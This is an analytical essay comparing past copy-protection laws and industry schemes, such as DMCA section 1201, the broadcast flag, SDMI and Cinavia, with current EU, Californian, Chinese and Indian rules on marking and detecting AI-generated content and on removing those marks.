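The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required manufacturers and importers of digital audio recorders for home use to build in a system that read a short code in recordings and blocked copying from a copy. The code showed whether copyright applied and whether the recording was already a copy. The act exempted professional machines. It also did not cover computers, because it applies only to devices designed or marketed primarily for recording audio. In 1999 a federal appeals court held in *RIAA v. Diamond Multimedia* that an early portable MP3 player also fell outside the act. The rule is still law, but by the time of Napster people were copying music on machines it did not cover.

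Macrovision's protection for video cassettes exploited a circuit in VHS recorders that adjusts the strength of the incoming signal. It added pulses to a part of the signal that televisions do not display, which made the circuit adjust the strength wrongly and spoiled the copy. A recorder that did not react to the pulses made a good copy, so Section 1201(k) of the US copyright code, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, required new VHS recorders sold from April 2000 to respond to them. Professional and second-hand machines were exempt. Congress allowed studios to put the pulses on cassettes and pay-per-view films, but nobody could use them to stop people from taping ordinary broadcasts. The section is still in force, although VHS recorders are no longer made.

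The broadcast flag was a signal that stations could add to their unencrypted digital television broadcasts. In November 2003, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, adopted a rule requiring receivers made from July 2005 to recognise the flag and pass flagged programmes only to approved recording and output technologies. Older receivers would have continued to ignore the flag. The rule never took effect because a federal appeals court ruled in May 2005, in *American Library Association v. FCC*, that the FCC had no power over what a receiver does with a programme after the transmission has ended.

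Two broader bills failed in Congress. Senator Fritz Hollings's 2002 bill would have required security technology in almost every device that handles digital media, including PCs. A 2005 House bill aimed at the "analog hole", which let people re-record a protected film from a player's unprotected analogue output. It would have required devices that convert analogue video to digital form to obey a flag and a watermark.

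Blu-ray players check for Cinavia, Verance's audio watermark for film soundtracks, because of a contract instead of a statute. Since 2012, the licence for AACS, the encryption system used on Blu-ray discs, has required new players to detect the mark. A player that finds it where it should not be, such as in a copy of a cinema soundtrack, mutes the sound or stops the film. Older players predate the requirement, and computer programs need no AACS licence to play unencrypted files. Both ignore the mark, so a pirated film that is muted on a new Blu-ray player may play normally on a laptop.

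All these measures were aimed at makers of new equipment. Older devices ignored the signal, as did types of device the drafters had left out. Cinavia had an advantage over the flags because companies need a licence to make players for encrypted Blu-ray discs, and that licence requires the detector. AI marks lack this advantage, because an image viewer can display a picture just as well without checking for a watermark, and its maker needs no permission from the company whose model generated the picture.

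### The case against built-in detectors

Biddle and colleagues considered mandatory watermark detectors in 2002, after the music industry had proposed them and while the Hollings bill was new. They called such schemes "doomed to failure" for commercial and technical reasons.

Ordinary DRM lets a computer play the protected catalogue in addition to everything its owner has copied from friends. A computer with a watermark detector refuses watermarked files, so it plays less than a rival model without one. Manufacturers would therefore not install detectors unless a law forced all of them to do so at once.

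The researchers thought a mandate would fail too, because simple changes to the content could remove every watermark they knew of or make it unreadable. A designer can make the detector undo possible distortions before it looks for the mark, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If a picture might have any of 100 scales, 100 angles and 100 shifts in each of two directions, the detector has 100 million combinations to try. A cheap player could not try them all every time it opened a file.

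Keys were another weakness. In most watermarking schemes, the detector needs the same secret key as the software that adds the mark, so in practice every device would contain the same key. Biddle and colleagues thought it naive to expect that key to stay secret for long. They considered public-key watermarks impractical and far less robust than public-key encryption.

Finally, the detector had to go in either a computer's software or its hardware. Users could replace a software detector, even one in the operating system, with a version that found nothing. A detector in a sound or video card was harder to replace, but the manufacturer could not repair it once someone had defeated it. The researchers expected a hardware detector to be useless within days, while the card's owner would expect the card to last for years and would resent having paid for it.

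The record mostly supports the commercial part of this argument. Manufacturers installed detectors where a statute or a licence they needed required them, and Congress did not pass the general mandate. The technical part seems to have been somewhat too sweeping, since studios and player makers have kept Cinavia going for well over a decade, although it does not address computers.

Much of the technical argument is also weaker when the detector runs on a platform's or provider's servers, because the person who uploads a picture can't replace the detector or extract its key. But the watermark still has to survive editing, and the commercial objection still applies in a different form, because a platform has to pay for the checks and a label may annoy the people who post the content. Providers have faced a similar conflict. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites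 a report that OpenAI left ChatGPT's text unmarked in 2024 partly because a watermark might have reduced use.

### Platform duties in California, China and Europe

California's Assembly Bill 853 contains the most detailed platform rules. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) defines a large online platform as a public social network, file-sharing service, mass messaging service or stand-alone search engine with more than two million monthly users. Before the platform section took effect, a second law, signed on 30 September 2026, rewrote it. Under the new text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a large platform must do the following from 1 January 2027:

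- detect whether content carries provenance data, meaning information about its origin and editing history;
- show users clearly whether that data identifies the content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI or recorded by a camera or similar device, and name the system or device;
- let users inspect the data, on the platform itself, through a link or as a download.

Where technically feasible, the platform must also avoid knowingly stripping the data. The 2025 version would have let a platform meet the inspection duty by offering the content for download with its data attached. The new version lets people download the data only in a format that cannot easily be attached to unrelated content, which makes forgery harder.

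A platform can ignore data that does not follow a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. Content Credentials should meet this requirement, but a watermark that only its maker's detector can read probably does not. So if a picture loses its metadata before it reaches the platform, the platform may have no duty to look for the remaining watermark, even though the main reason to use a watermark is that it can survive such a loss.

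From 2027, AB 853 also prohibits websites that offer AI systems for download from knowingly offering one that fails to place the disclosures California requires. This rule covers open-weight models at the point of distribution, but a user can still switch off the marking after downloading a compliant system. From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must ensure that their new devices embed a hidden record of origin by default in what they capture. Like the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, this is a device mandate, but the devices only have to write a mark and never have to refuse a recording, so buyers have less reason to look for a device without the feature.

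An early draft of AB 853 also covered web browsers and messaging platforms in general. Muffett attacked the draft as a return to DRM in *Digital Rights Management (DRM) doesn’t work*. Messaging apps such as Signal shrink pictures before sending them, which invalidates a Content Credential. To sign a new one, the app would need a secret key on the user's phone, where it would be as exposed as the keys in DVD players. A social network that resizes pictures on its own servers can keep the signing key there. The enacted version dropped browsers and covers only messaging services that let someone reach more than 100 users at once, though a private messenger with large groups could still fall under it.

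Muffett also passes on a reader's observation that much of any social media feed consists of cropped screenshots from other platforms, without the original metadata.

China's labelling measures, which have applied to platforms since September 2025, also cover content whose mark is missing. A platform must check a file's metadata for the implicit label and, if it finds one, tell users that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no label but the person posting the content declares it as AI-generated, the platform must tell users that it is possibly generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of generation, it must tell users that the content is suspected of being generated. The platform also adds its own name or code and a content number to the metadata. Readers learn more from these three levels of certainty than from a yes or no, but the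 third depends on the platform's own judgement about unmarked content.

In the European Union, Article 50 requires providers to mark content but does not require platforms to read the marks. Bontcheva and colleagues only "encourage" signatories that run a platform or search engine to preserve metadata, and encourage providers to help build detectors into platforms. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, puts more pressure on platforms. Guidelines under that act recommend that very large platforms clearly label synthetic images, sound and video that falsely appear authentic, according to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026). They also recommend giving users simple tools to label their own posts, and keeping the label when others share a post on the same platform. If someone downloads a copy and posts it on another platform, it has to go through that platform's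 checks from the beginning.

### What happened to marked files

Many platforms had promised to read marks before any of these laws applied to them. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found nine that described looking for embedded signals such as Content Credentials: Behance, DeviantArt, Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Journalists have tested several of these platforms by posting AI-generated files and counting how many were labeled.

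In October 2025 the online publication Indicator made 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. The companies that responded did not dispute the findings.

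The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested whether the mark itself survived. Its reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube added a disclosure, "Altered or synthetic content", which did not mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to click to open. One video is not enough to estimate how often any platform labels AI videos, but the loss of credentials on all eight suggests that they normally removed metadata.

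Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. It reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what it posted, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, partly because Google had begun to attach Content Credentials more consistently to its generators' output.

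Whether a file got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device that uploaded it and the platform. Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images from its meta.ai site, although it sits on the steering committee of the group behind them. Meta instead used an older metadata field from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, apparently because they did not check that field. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's Content Credentials but not Google's, although both companies used the same standard. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who works on the standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

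A reader sees a label only if the generator marks the file, the mark survives the upload, the platform reads that kind of mark, and the platform shows the result. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, readers see a label on only 66% of the content. A high success rate at one company can still leave many AI images unlabelled.

None of the people posting these files tried to remove a mark, so the low rates reflect ordinary use. For most platforms, they were lower than one would expect from users' own editing. But both Indicator audits and the Post's test came before Article 50 began to apply and before California's platform rules, so they measure what voluntary promises achieved. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". If he is right about the cause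 of the low rates, an enforceable duty should raise them noticeably in 2027, at least for Content Credentials. Problems caused by different metadata formats and software faults may take longer to fix.

The platforms have announced more checks. TikTok joined the C2PA steering committee in July 2026 (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026). In November, X was testing a way to detect and tag AI posts automatically (Hutchinson, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026). Instagram has also put more of the burden on the people who post. IBTimes UK's *Meta Blocks Unlabelled Photorealistic AI Images From Instagram Recommendations* (2026) reports that Meta will stop recommending realistic AI-generated images, video and audio on Instagram and Facebook if their creators have not disclosed their origin. Creators can appeal if Meta wrongly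 identifies their work as AI-generated.

Meta's policy makes marking more like copy protection, because detection can now lead to a penalty. A creator who wants to reach new viewers can avoid the penalty by adding a label. But a creator who expects the label to put people off now has a reason to remove the mark. Most people posting AI pictures had no such reason when platforms ignored the mark.

### Who can check for a mark

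When a platform shows no label, anyone can check a file's Content Credentials if the file still has them. Readers can check for a watermark only if the provider gives them access to its detector. In October 2025, according to the Post, OpenAI used its Sora detector only internally and Google's SynthID detector was not open to the public.

Access to image detectors has improved considerably since then. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of platform labelling under EU law, checked its test files with a C2PA tool, OpenAI's ChatGPT Verify and Google's Gemini. Gemini detected SynthID in pictures from OpenAI and Runway as well as Google, so one tool now covers several providers. A picture from xAI's Grok had Content Credentials, but neither OpenAI's nor Google's checker detected a mark in it. If a platform removed that picture's metadata, these tools would have nothing left to detect. Reinisch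 (2026) writes in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that Meta has released a research demo for checking whether an image came from Meta AI.

Asking a chatbot whether content is AI-generated is convenient, but the reliability of the answer depends on the detector the chatbot uses. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, gave Gemini five images from Google's own generator after removing their watermarks, presumably the visible ones. Gemini identified all five as AI-generated. It did much worse with videos from Sora. A reader who does not know which watermarks a chatbot can detect may mistake a guess based on the picture's appearance for the result of a technical test.

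Ordinary readers cannot yet use Claude's text detector, though Anthropic plans to widen access over time. Anthropic does not list social media platforms among the groups eligible to use it, so a platform may be unable to label a Claude text that someone pastes into a post. California's platform rules are unlikely to change this, because the state does not require AI-generated text to be marked.

A reader who suspects that a chatbot wrote an article therefore has to find an eligible organisation that is willing to test it. A university can test an essay, and a newspaper may test a prominent speech, but nobody will test most product reviews or forum posts. Bontcheva and colleagues soften the restriction by guaranteeing such organisations unlimited free checks. Whoever runs a check can also download a digitally signed result with the time and a hash of the content. A fact-checker could publish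 this result so that readers could confirm it matches the text they are reading, although readers would still have to trust the provider's detector.

Limited access also hinders attackers, as the attacks on watermarks showed. Biddle and colleagues made a similar point in 2002 about fingerprinting, in which a seller hides the buyer's identity in each copy and keeps the means of reading it private. A buyer who tampers with the copy cannot be sure the identity is gone.

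California now explicitly allows providers to limit access to their checking tools to prevent malicious use, although the tools must remain free. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that Senate Bill 1000, in force since 30 September 2026, made this and several other changes to the state's original act. The duties now apply to publicly accessible generators of any size, as the bill removed the threshold of one million monthly users. Providers no longer have to offer a visible label. A process of notice, correction and reporting has replaced the rule on revoking licences within 96 hours. It is still unclear which limits on access are reasonable, and a provider could cite a vague fear of misuse to keep out critics as well as attackers.

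Readers may also need a detector long after the provider no longer wants to maintain it. Under the EU code, a signatory that replaces its detector must ensure that the new one recognises content marked earlier. If the signatory closes or abandons its detector without replacing it, it must hand the detector to the market surveillance authorities. The authorities could then check old content, but the code does not require them to offer the public a way to do so.

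## Laws against removing protection or marks

Lawmakers seldom required devices to look for a protection signal, but many banned defeating protection. Such a ban can make even a weak lock more useful, because the rights holder can go to court when the lock fails. AI marks have much less legal protection of this kind. China forbids people to remove them maliciously, while the EU requires providers to add them but does not expressly forbid anyone else to remove them.

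### Bans on acts and bans on tools

The pattern comes from two treaties that members of the World Intellectual Property Organization agreed on in December 1996, one for authors and one for performers and record producers. Both require legal remedies against circumventing protection and against removing rights-management information (the electronic data that identify a work, its owner or its terms of use), but neither mentions tools for doing either.

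The United States went further in section 1201 of its copyright code, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The section treats controls on access differently from controls on copying, and it has separate rules for acts and tools:

| | Control on access, such as a DVD's encryption | Control on copying |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past it yourself | Banned | Not banned as such |
| Making or supplying a tool for it | Banned | Banned |

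Congress left the gap at the top right on purpose, because some copying is fair use and copying that is not fair use already infringes copyright. But the gap does little for people who cannot write their own software to bypass the protection, because nobody may legally supply it to them.

A product counts as a banned tool if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if its supplier markets it for circumvention. Rights holders generally do not have to show that anyone then copied the work unlawfully, although one federal appeals court has required some link with infringement. Breaking these rules wilfully and for profit carries up to five years in prison for a first offence.

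Section 1201 protects a measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. In the DeCSS case, the defendants argued that the DVD encryption system CSS failed this test because its 40-bit cipher was so weak. The trial judge rejected the argument. A measure is effective in this sense if a user normally needs a key or something similar from the rights holder to get at the work. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a provider complies only if its marking solution is itself "effective". The provider therefore bears the legal risk of a weak mark, whereas copyright law put the risk of a weak lock on whoever broke it.

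Section 1202 covers copyright management information, the American term for rights-management information. It prohibits anyone from intentionally removing or altering this information without the copyright owner's authority if they know or should know that doing so will help or hide an infringement. It does not ban tools for removing or altering the information. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 per violation.

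Article 6 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive bans circumvention and the trade in tools for it, without the American distinction between access and copying. The ban also covers possessing such tools for commercial purposes. Article 7 is similar to section 1202 and also requires a link with infringement. Under the directive's preamble, the protection should not hinder research into cryptography.

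### What happened in court, and out of it

In *Universal v. Corley*, the studios sued Eric Corley for publishing DeCSS, which others had written, on the website of his hacker magazine, *2600*. In August 2000 the trial court ordered him to stop posting the program and to stop knowingly linking to it, and the appeals court upheld the order the following year. Corley argued that computer code is speech. The judges agreed that it can be, but held that Congress could regulate what this code did when somebody ran it. They also held that fair use does not give people a right to the most convenient or highest-quality copy, and noted that a critic who wanted a clip could point a camera at the screen.

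Jon Johansen, who had written DeCSS, fared better in Norway, which had no comparable law at the time. Prosecutors charged him under a general ban on breaking into other people's data, and two courts acquitted him in 2003.

The music industry's dispute with Edward Felten's team never produced a ruling on the law. A workshop in Pittsburgh had accepted the team's paper on the SDMI watermarks. On 9 April 2001 Matthew Oppenheim, secretary of the SDMI Foundation and a lawyer for the American record companies' trade association, urged Felten in a letter to withdraw the paper and have the copies in the workshop's materials destroyed. According to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*, Oppenheim relied on the entrants' click-through agreement, which allowed attacks only on the sample files and reserved SDMI's rights under the DMCA for everything else. One of the watermarks,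 Verance's, was already in commercial use, and Oppenheim argued that the paper would help people remove it from real recordings.

Copies of the letter went to Princeton's chief lawyer, the head of Felten's department, and the workshop's chair and a commanding officer at the US Naval Research Laboratory. On 26 April Felten told the workshop that the team would not present its paper because the industry had threatened the researchers, the organisers and both groups' employers. Stereophile reports that the letter and the full paper were already on the web by then. The team asked a court to confirm its right to publish, and the industry replied that it had never meant to sue. The researchers presented the paper at another conference that August. A judge then dismissed their case, so it remained unclear whether a scientific paper can count as a banned tool.

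The first prominent criminal case under section 1201 concerned e-books. In July 2001 FBI agents in Las Vegas arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a programmer at the Russian company ElcomSoft, after he spoke at a hackers' conference. He had worked on a program that removed restrictions from Adobe's e-books and that ElcomSoft could lawfully sell in Russia. Adobe had complained to the FBI but withdrew its support for the prosecution within a week of the arrest. Sklyarov spent about three weeks in custody and could not go home until December, when prosecutors agreed to set aside the charges in return for his testimony. A year later a jury acquitted ElcomSoft.

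Companies that sold DVD-copying software to the American public did worse. In *321 Studios v. MGM* (2004), a federal court ordered 321 Studios to stop selling programs that decrypted DVDs, and the company closed the same year. RealNetworks' more cautious program, RealDVD, kept copied films encrypted and tied them to a few computers, and the company held a CSS licence. A court still blocked sales of RealDVD in *RealNetworks v. DVD Copy Control Association* (2009).

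### Whom the law restrained

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that represented Felten, has long argued that section 1201 did little to stop copying but deterred researchers and legitimate businesses. The DVD cases fit this argument. RealNetworks and 321 Studios were easy to identify and sue, and they obeyed the courts. But anyone could download VLC, a free media player from a French non-profit, which plays encrypted DVDs without a licensed key.

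Something similar happened in 2007 with the key that opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on the market. The authority behind the discs' encryption demanded that websites take the key down. The news-sharing site Digg complied, but so many of its users reposted the key that the site stopped removing it.

Researchers had more to lose than anonymous users. In August 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had found a serious flaw in HDCP, the encryption on video cables, but would not publish it because he feared prosecution when he travelled to the United States. Crosby and colleagues published their own attack on HDCP a few months later, so the threat of prosecution did not keep the weakness secret. Manufacturers went on building the flawed system into televisions.

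The lack of lawsuits against individuals for breaking copy protection is only weak evidence that the law had no effect on them. Rights holders had little reason to sue someone for copying a DVD at home, and when record companies sued thousands of people for sharing music, they used ordinary copyright law. Customers who might have bought a copying program in a shop had to find one online and trust a stranger's software, and some presumably did not bother. Nobody can know how many DVDs people would have copied if 321 Studios had stayed in business.

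The law also restrained companies less than its wording suggests. ElcomSoft won its case, and in 2004 American appeals courts refused to let makers of printers and garage-door openers use section 1201 against rivals who sold compatible parts. On balance, the claim holds for companies that sold copying products openly, and in part for researchers, whose work was usually published late or by somebody else. It is plausible but unproven for private copiers.

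A ban on removal tools might work somewhat better for AI marks than it did for films. One person with a copying program could supply films to everyone else, but each user who wants unmarked output needs a remover. Even a ban that only kept removers out of app stores and advertisements would deter people who don't care enough to search for one.

### The three-yearly exemptions

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the US Copyright Office, can exempt particular kinds of work from the ban on getting past access controls. Applicants have to show that the ban hinders a lawful use. The Librarian has let people unlock mobile phones, take short clips from DVDs for teaching and documentaries, and examine software for security flaws.

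Each exemption expires unless the Librarian renews it. In 2012 the Librarian declined to let owners of new phones unlock them, and Congress restored the permission two years later. An exemption also lifts only the ban on breaking the protection, so a film lecturer may decrypt a disc to show a clip in class, but nobody may sell the lecturer a program designed to do so.

Section 1201 also has some permanent exceptions, but they fit the work of Felten's team poorly. One covers encryption research, whereas a watermark hides a signal without scrambling anything. Another covers security testing with the permission of the computer's owner or operator, which doesn't really describe an attack on a piece of music. The Librarian created a broader exemption for security research in 2015 and widened it in 2018, long after the SDMI dispute.

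In 2024 the Copyright Office advised against a new exemption for researchers who test generative AI systems for bias and other faults. It found that their main difficulties, such as companies closing their accounts, came from the companies' own rules and not from section 1201. Researchers who study AI marks on hosted services may face the same difficulties, which an exemption from copyright law would not fix.

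### Who may remove an AI mark

Some rules apply to the person who removes a mark, some to the supplier of the removal tool, and some only to the companies that handle the content.

| Place | Removing a mark | Supplying a remover |
|---|---|---|
| EU | No express ban in the AI Act | No express ban in the AI Act; signatories to the Code of Practice promise not to |
| China | Banned if malicious | Banned if it helps others remove marks maliciously |
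| India | Rules address online services, not private users | Services that offer AI generation must not enable removal |
| California | Large platforms must avoid knowingly stripping provenance data from 2027 | Not among the main duties of the AI Transparency Act |
| US Congress (COPIED bill) | Would ban removal that furthers a deceptive commercial practice | No separate ban |

**European Union.** Stanciuc relays that Dmitri Roussinov, a computer scientist at the University of Strathclyde, told Business Insider that nothing in the AI Act explicitly forbids outsiders from trying to remove marks. IT之家's *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026), a fuller account of the same interviews, quotes Konrad Kollnig of Maastricht University's law and technology lab, who thinks neither the Act nor Anthropic's terms seem to stop anyone from developing or sharing a removal tool. Users who pass off Claude's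 output as human work may still have a problem, because Anthropic's usage policy forbids that.

When Business Insider asked the European Commission about the removal of marks, a spokesperson pointed to providers' duty to make marks that withstand attack. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) take the same approach. They define robustness to include resistance to adversarial attacks as well as common alterations. They also "strongly" encourage platforms and broadcasters to preserve marks, but set no penalty for an outsider who removes one.

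The Code of Practice, by Bontcheva and colleagues, is meant to fill part of this gap through contracts. It requires signatories to forbid the intentional removal of metadata marks in their terms of use or documentation, with exceptions for legitimate purposes such as security audits and research. This clause does not mention watermarks. For open-source systems, signatories need only tell users that leaving the metadata alone is good practice. Signatories also promise not to sell or promote tools whose purpose is to circumvent the marks, including watermarks.

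Contracts are a weak substitute for a law against removing marks. A provider can close the account of a customer who strips the mark from a picture, but it has no contract with someone who finds the picture on social media and strips the mark. The drafters acknowledge that signatories cannot guarantee compliance downstream.

The AI Act requires a business that uses AI to make a deepfake (a "deployer") to label it visibly, whether or not the AI provider's mark is still there. This duty does not cover a business that only passes on a deepfake someone else made, or people who make one for personal reasons. *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, finds no clear answer to who is liable if a bad actor strips a robust mark from a deepfake and spreads the result. The provider has a good defence if its marking met the state of the art. On the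 European Commission's reading, a platform that only hosts the deepfake is not a deployer. If the person who made the deepfake did so for personal reasons, it is quite possible that nobody has broken the AI Act, no matter who stripped the mark, although laws on fraud, defamation or online platforms may still apply.

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) contain the broadest ban. No organisation or individual may maliciously delete, alter, fabricate or conceal the required labels, or supply tools or services that help others do so. The ban covers visible labels and metadata. The measures do not define "maliciously", and they leave penalties to other laws.

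Qian (2026), in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, looked at how the measures had worked after almost ten months. The Cyberspace Administration has acted against services that remove labels, and TMTPost (2026) reports that the social network RedNote threatens severe penalties for tutorials on removal. Yet Qian found label removers on GitHub and for sale on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. Some AI companies offer editing services that remove the visible labels they themselves add.

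Some of the demand for removal tools has little to do with deception. ByteDance's image generator Dreamina puts a visible mark on free users' pictures but not on paying users' pictures, so removing the mark lets a free user avoid paying for a subscription. Chinese law allows providers to supply images without the visible mark under certain conditions, including that the metadata label stays in the file. Qian also describes writers and artists who looked for ways to avoid being flagged after platforms wrongly labeled their own work as AI-generated.

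China's experience shows that banning removal tools does not eliminate them from the market within a year. It does not show how many people use the tools, or how many more would without the ban. Enforcement is also limited relative to the volume of content. One campaign removed 960,000 pieces of problematic content of all kinds in two months, while people in China upload more than 130 million videos a day.

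India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect in February 2026. A service that lets people create synthetic content must label it and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or a similar record of origin. The service must not let users remove or suppress the label or the record. This resembles a ban on removal tools, but it applies to the generator's own features. It does not make a private user liable for taking a screenshot.

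California's AI Transparency Act imposes duties on makers of AI generators, large platforms, websites that host AI systems and makers of recording devices. These groups do not appear to include someone who strips the metadata from their own picture, or a programmer who publishes a tool for doing so.

Several federal bills would have gone further. Fábrega and colleagues analysed 43 bills and laws on AI content from the United States and the EU, dating from January 2022 to January 2025, and recorded a ban on removing watermarks among the requirements. Only seven of the 43 had become law. The best-known bill with such a ban is the COPIED Act, which senators introduced in 2024 and again in 2025. It would forbid anyone to knowingly remove or disable provenance information to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. The ban would cover a seller who removed the mark from a fake product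 photograph, but probably not a student who removed one from an essay. Platforms would face a stricter rule, with an exception for research into their own security.

### Could copyright law protect AI marks?

The United States already has a law against removing watermarks, at least from copyrighted works. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies on July 21, 2023*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review (2024), classifies watermarks as copyright management information under section 1202. It suggests giving AI companies the copyright in their systems' output by default, so that they have a financial reason to keep their marks working. The comment concedes that it is "a significant assumption" that AI output can have copyright at all.

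That assumption has become harder to defend. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author. Two months earlier, the Copyright Office had concluded that writing a prompt does not normally make someone the author of the output. Human work that the user has arranged or edited with AI can still qualify for copyright, so some marked files contain copyrighted material.

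Section 1202 would rarely apply even to those files. The information has to concern such things as the work's title, author, owner or terms of use, and a mark that records only "AI-generated" includes none of these. Content Credentials that name a photographer are a better fit. The law also forbids only removal without the copyright owner's authority. AI companies commonly give users whatever rights exist in the output, so a user who removes the mark from their own picture may be the person whose permission is required. The removal must also help or hide an infringement. A student who hides a chatbot's role in an essay deceives the university but infringes nobody's copyright. Giving AI companies the copyright would solve the permission problem but would not change the infringement requirement.

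Section 1201 fits even less well, because an AI mark does not stop anyone from opening or copying a file. Oppenheim had a better argument in 2001, since SDMI's watermarks were part of a system that could block a song from playing. Section 1201 might still protect a detector. Detector software can itself be copyrighted, and if a provider released it encrypted, someone who broke the encryption to look for the watermark key could be circumventing an access control.

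European copyright law leads to much the same result. Article 6 protects measures that restrict what people can do with a work, and a mark does not restrict use. Article 7 requires a link with infringement.

### Must a remover mark its own output?

Roussinov noted that a tool that removes marks by rewriting text with AI also generates text, so Article 50(2) may require its provider to mark the output too. If so, a website that sold this service in the EU would have to replace another company's mark with its own, and the customer's text would still be marked.

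Whether the duty applies depends on how much the tool changes the text. The European Commission's guidelines exempt grammar correction and minor polishing but require a mark on paraphrases that change a text's "style, structure and meaning". A typical remover aims to change the wording and keep the meaning, so its provider could argue that it does not fit this description. Elsewhere, the guidelines treat editing as substantial if it materially affects "meaning, style or intent", so a material change of style alone would be enough. The second passage is the better guide because it states the general rule, but the guidelines are not binding and only a court can settle the point.

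Other tools for removing marks would escape the rule more easily. A program that only deletes metadata generates nothing. If a program redraws a picture with no visible difference, its maker can claim that it has not substantially altered the input, and that claim gets stronger as the program improves. Makers of tools that remove marks by translating the text could also try to rely on the exemption for translation.

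If a remover sends text to a hosted model that marks its output, the new version will carry that model's watermark, whatever the remover's developer intends. If the remover runs on an open-weight model that doesn't mark its output, the developer has to add a mark. This duty still applies to a complete AI system released as open source, though the Commission exempts separate components. A private person who rewrites their own text on their own computer is not placing a system on the market and has no duty to mark anything.

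### Researchers who test marks

Testing whether marks work requires attacking them, and a broad ban on removal could prevent that. The EU's position is fairly favourable to such testing, since the AI Act does not ban removal and researchers therefore need no exemption. The Code's exception for research stops signatories from using their metadata clause against legitimate studies. But signatories need not allow every experiment on their services, and other terms, such as a ban on reverse engineering, may still hinder research. SDMI's letter relied on an agreement of this kind.

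China's measures contain no express exception for research. A scientist who removes a label to test it would have to argue that this was not done "maliciously", and one who publishes the removal software would risk regulators treating it as a tool for others' malicious use. The COPIED bill's general ban would not apply to a laboratory test that deceives nobody.

The AI Act also excludes systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research, together with their output. A university can therefore build a remover that rewrites text and study the results without marking them. If it offers the same system to the public online, the exclusion no longer applies, and the university, like a commercial provider, has to work out whether the rewritten text needs a mark.

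## Why companies struggled to agree on a common scheme

A law can require every provider to mark its output, but it cannot easily make rival companies choose the same method or read one another's marks. The companies behind copy protection had the same difficulty. They agreed on a scheme for DVDs, where the film studios controlled something every manufacturer needed, but not for digital music, where the record companies had no such control.

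### The licence that came with the DVD

Three industries had to cooperate before the DVD could succeed. Film studios wanted protection against copying, electronics companies wanted to sell players, and computer companies wanted DVD drives in PCs without letting Hollywood redesign the PC. The computer companies rejected an early plan for copy flags and a law requiring every device to follow them. The studios instead released their films on encrypted discs that could not be played without a key, so anyone who wanted to sell players had to sign the licence for CSS, the encryption system.

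The licence also let the studios impose rules that had little to do with encryption. Manufacturers had to add Macrovision's anti-copying pulses to the player's analogue output and enforce region codes, which stop a disc sold in one part of the world from playing in another. Hardly any buyers wanted these features. Manufacturers accepted them because they needed the licence and their competitors had to follow the same rules. The licence was also cheap, with a modest administrative fee and no royalty, according to the trial court in the DeCSS case. Some manufacturers still evaded the region rule by leaving in a hidden menu where the owner could switch off the check.

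### SDMI and the rival video watermarks

The record companies' trade associations launched the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) in December 1998 so that companies could agree on a standard, and well over a hundred joined. Outsiders attacked its watermarks in the public challenge of 2000.

Record companies wanted portable players to block pirated songs. Device makers wanted players in the shops by Christmas 1999, and feared that nobody would buy one that wouldn't play the MP3 files people already had. Each watermark vendor wanted SDMI to choose its own technology, because the winner could collect a fee on every player. Record companies also had less leverage over manufacturers than film studios did, because they had been selling music on unencrypted CDs since the early 1980s. Anyone with a computer could turn a CD into MP3 files, so a manufacturer could sell a useful player without the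 record companies' permission.

In July 1999 SDMI published a specification that postponed the conflict by letting players accept any music file for the time being. Once SDMI had chosen a screening technology, owners would have to upgrade their players to play new releases, and the upgraded players would reject pirated copies of those releases. The challenge was part of the search for that technology. In May 2001 SDMI announced that its members could not agree on any of the candidates, and suspended its work. The successful attacks probably made agreement harder. But even with an unbroken watermark, device makers would have had to pay for a feature that made their products less useful. That October Apple launched the iPod, which played unprotected MP3 files and did not check for SDMI's mark.

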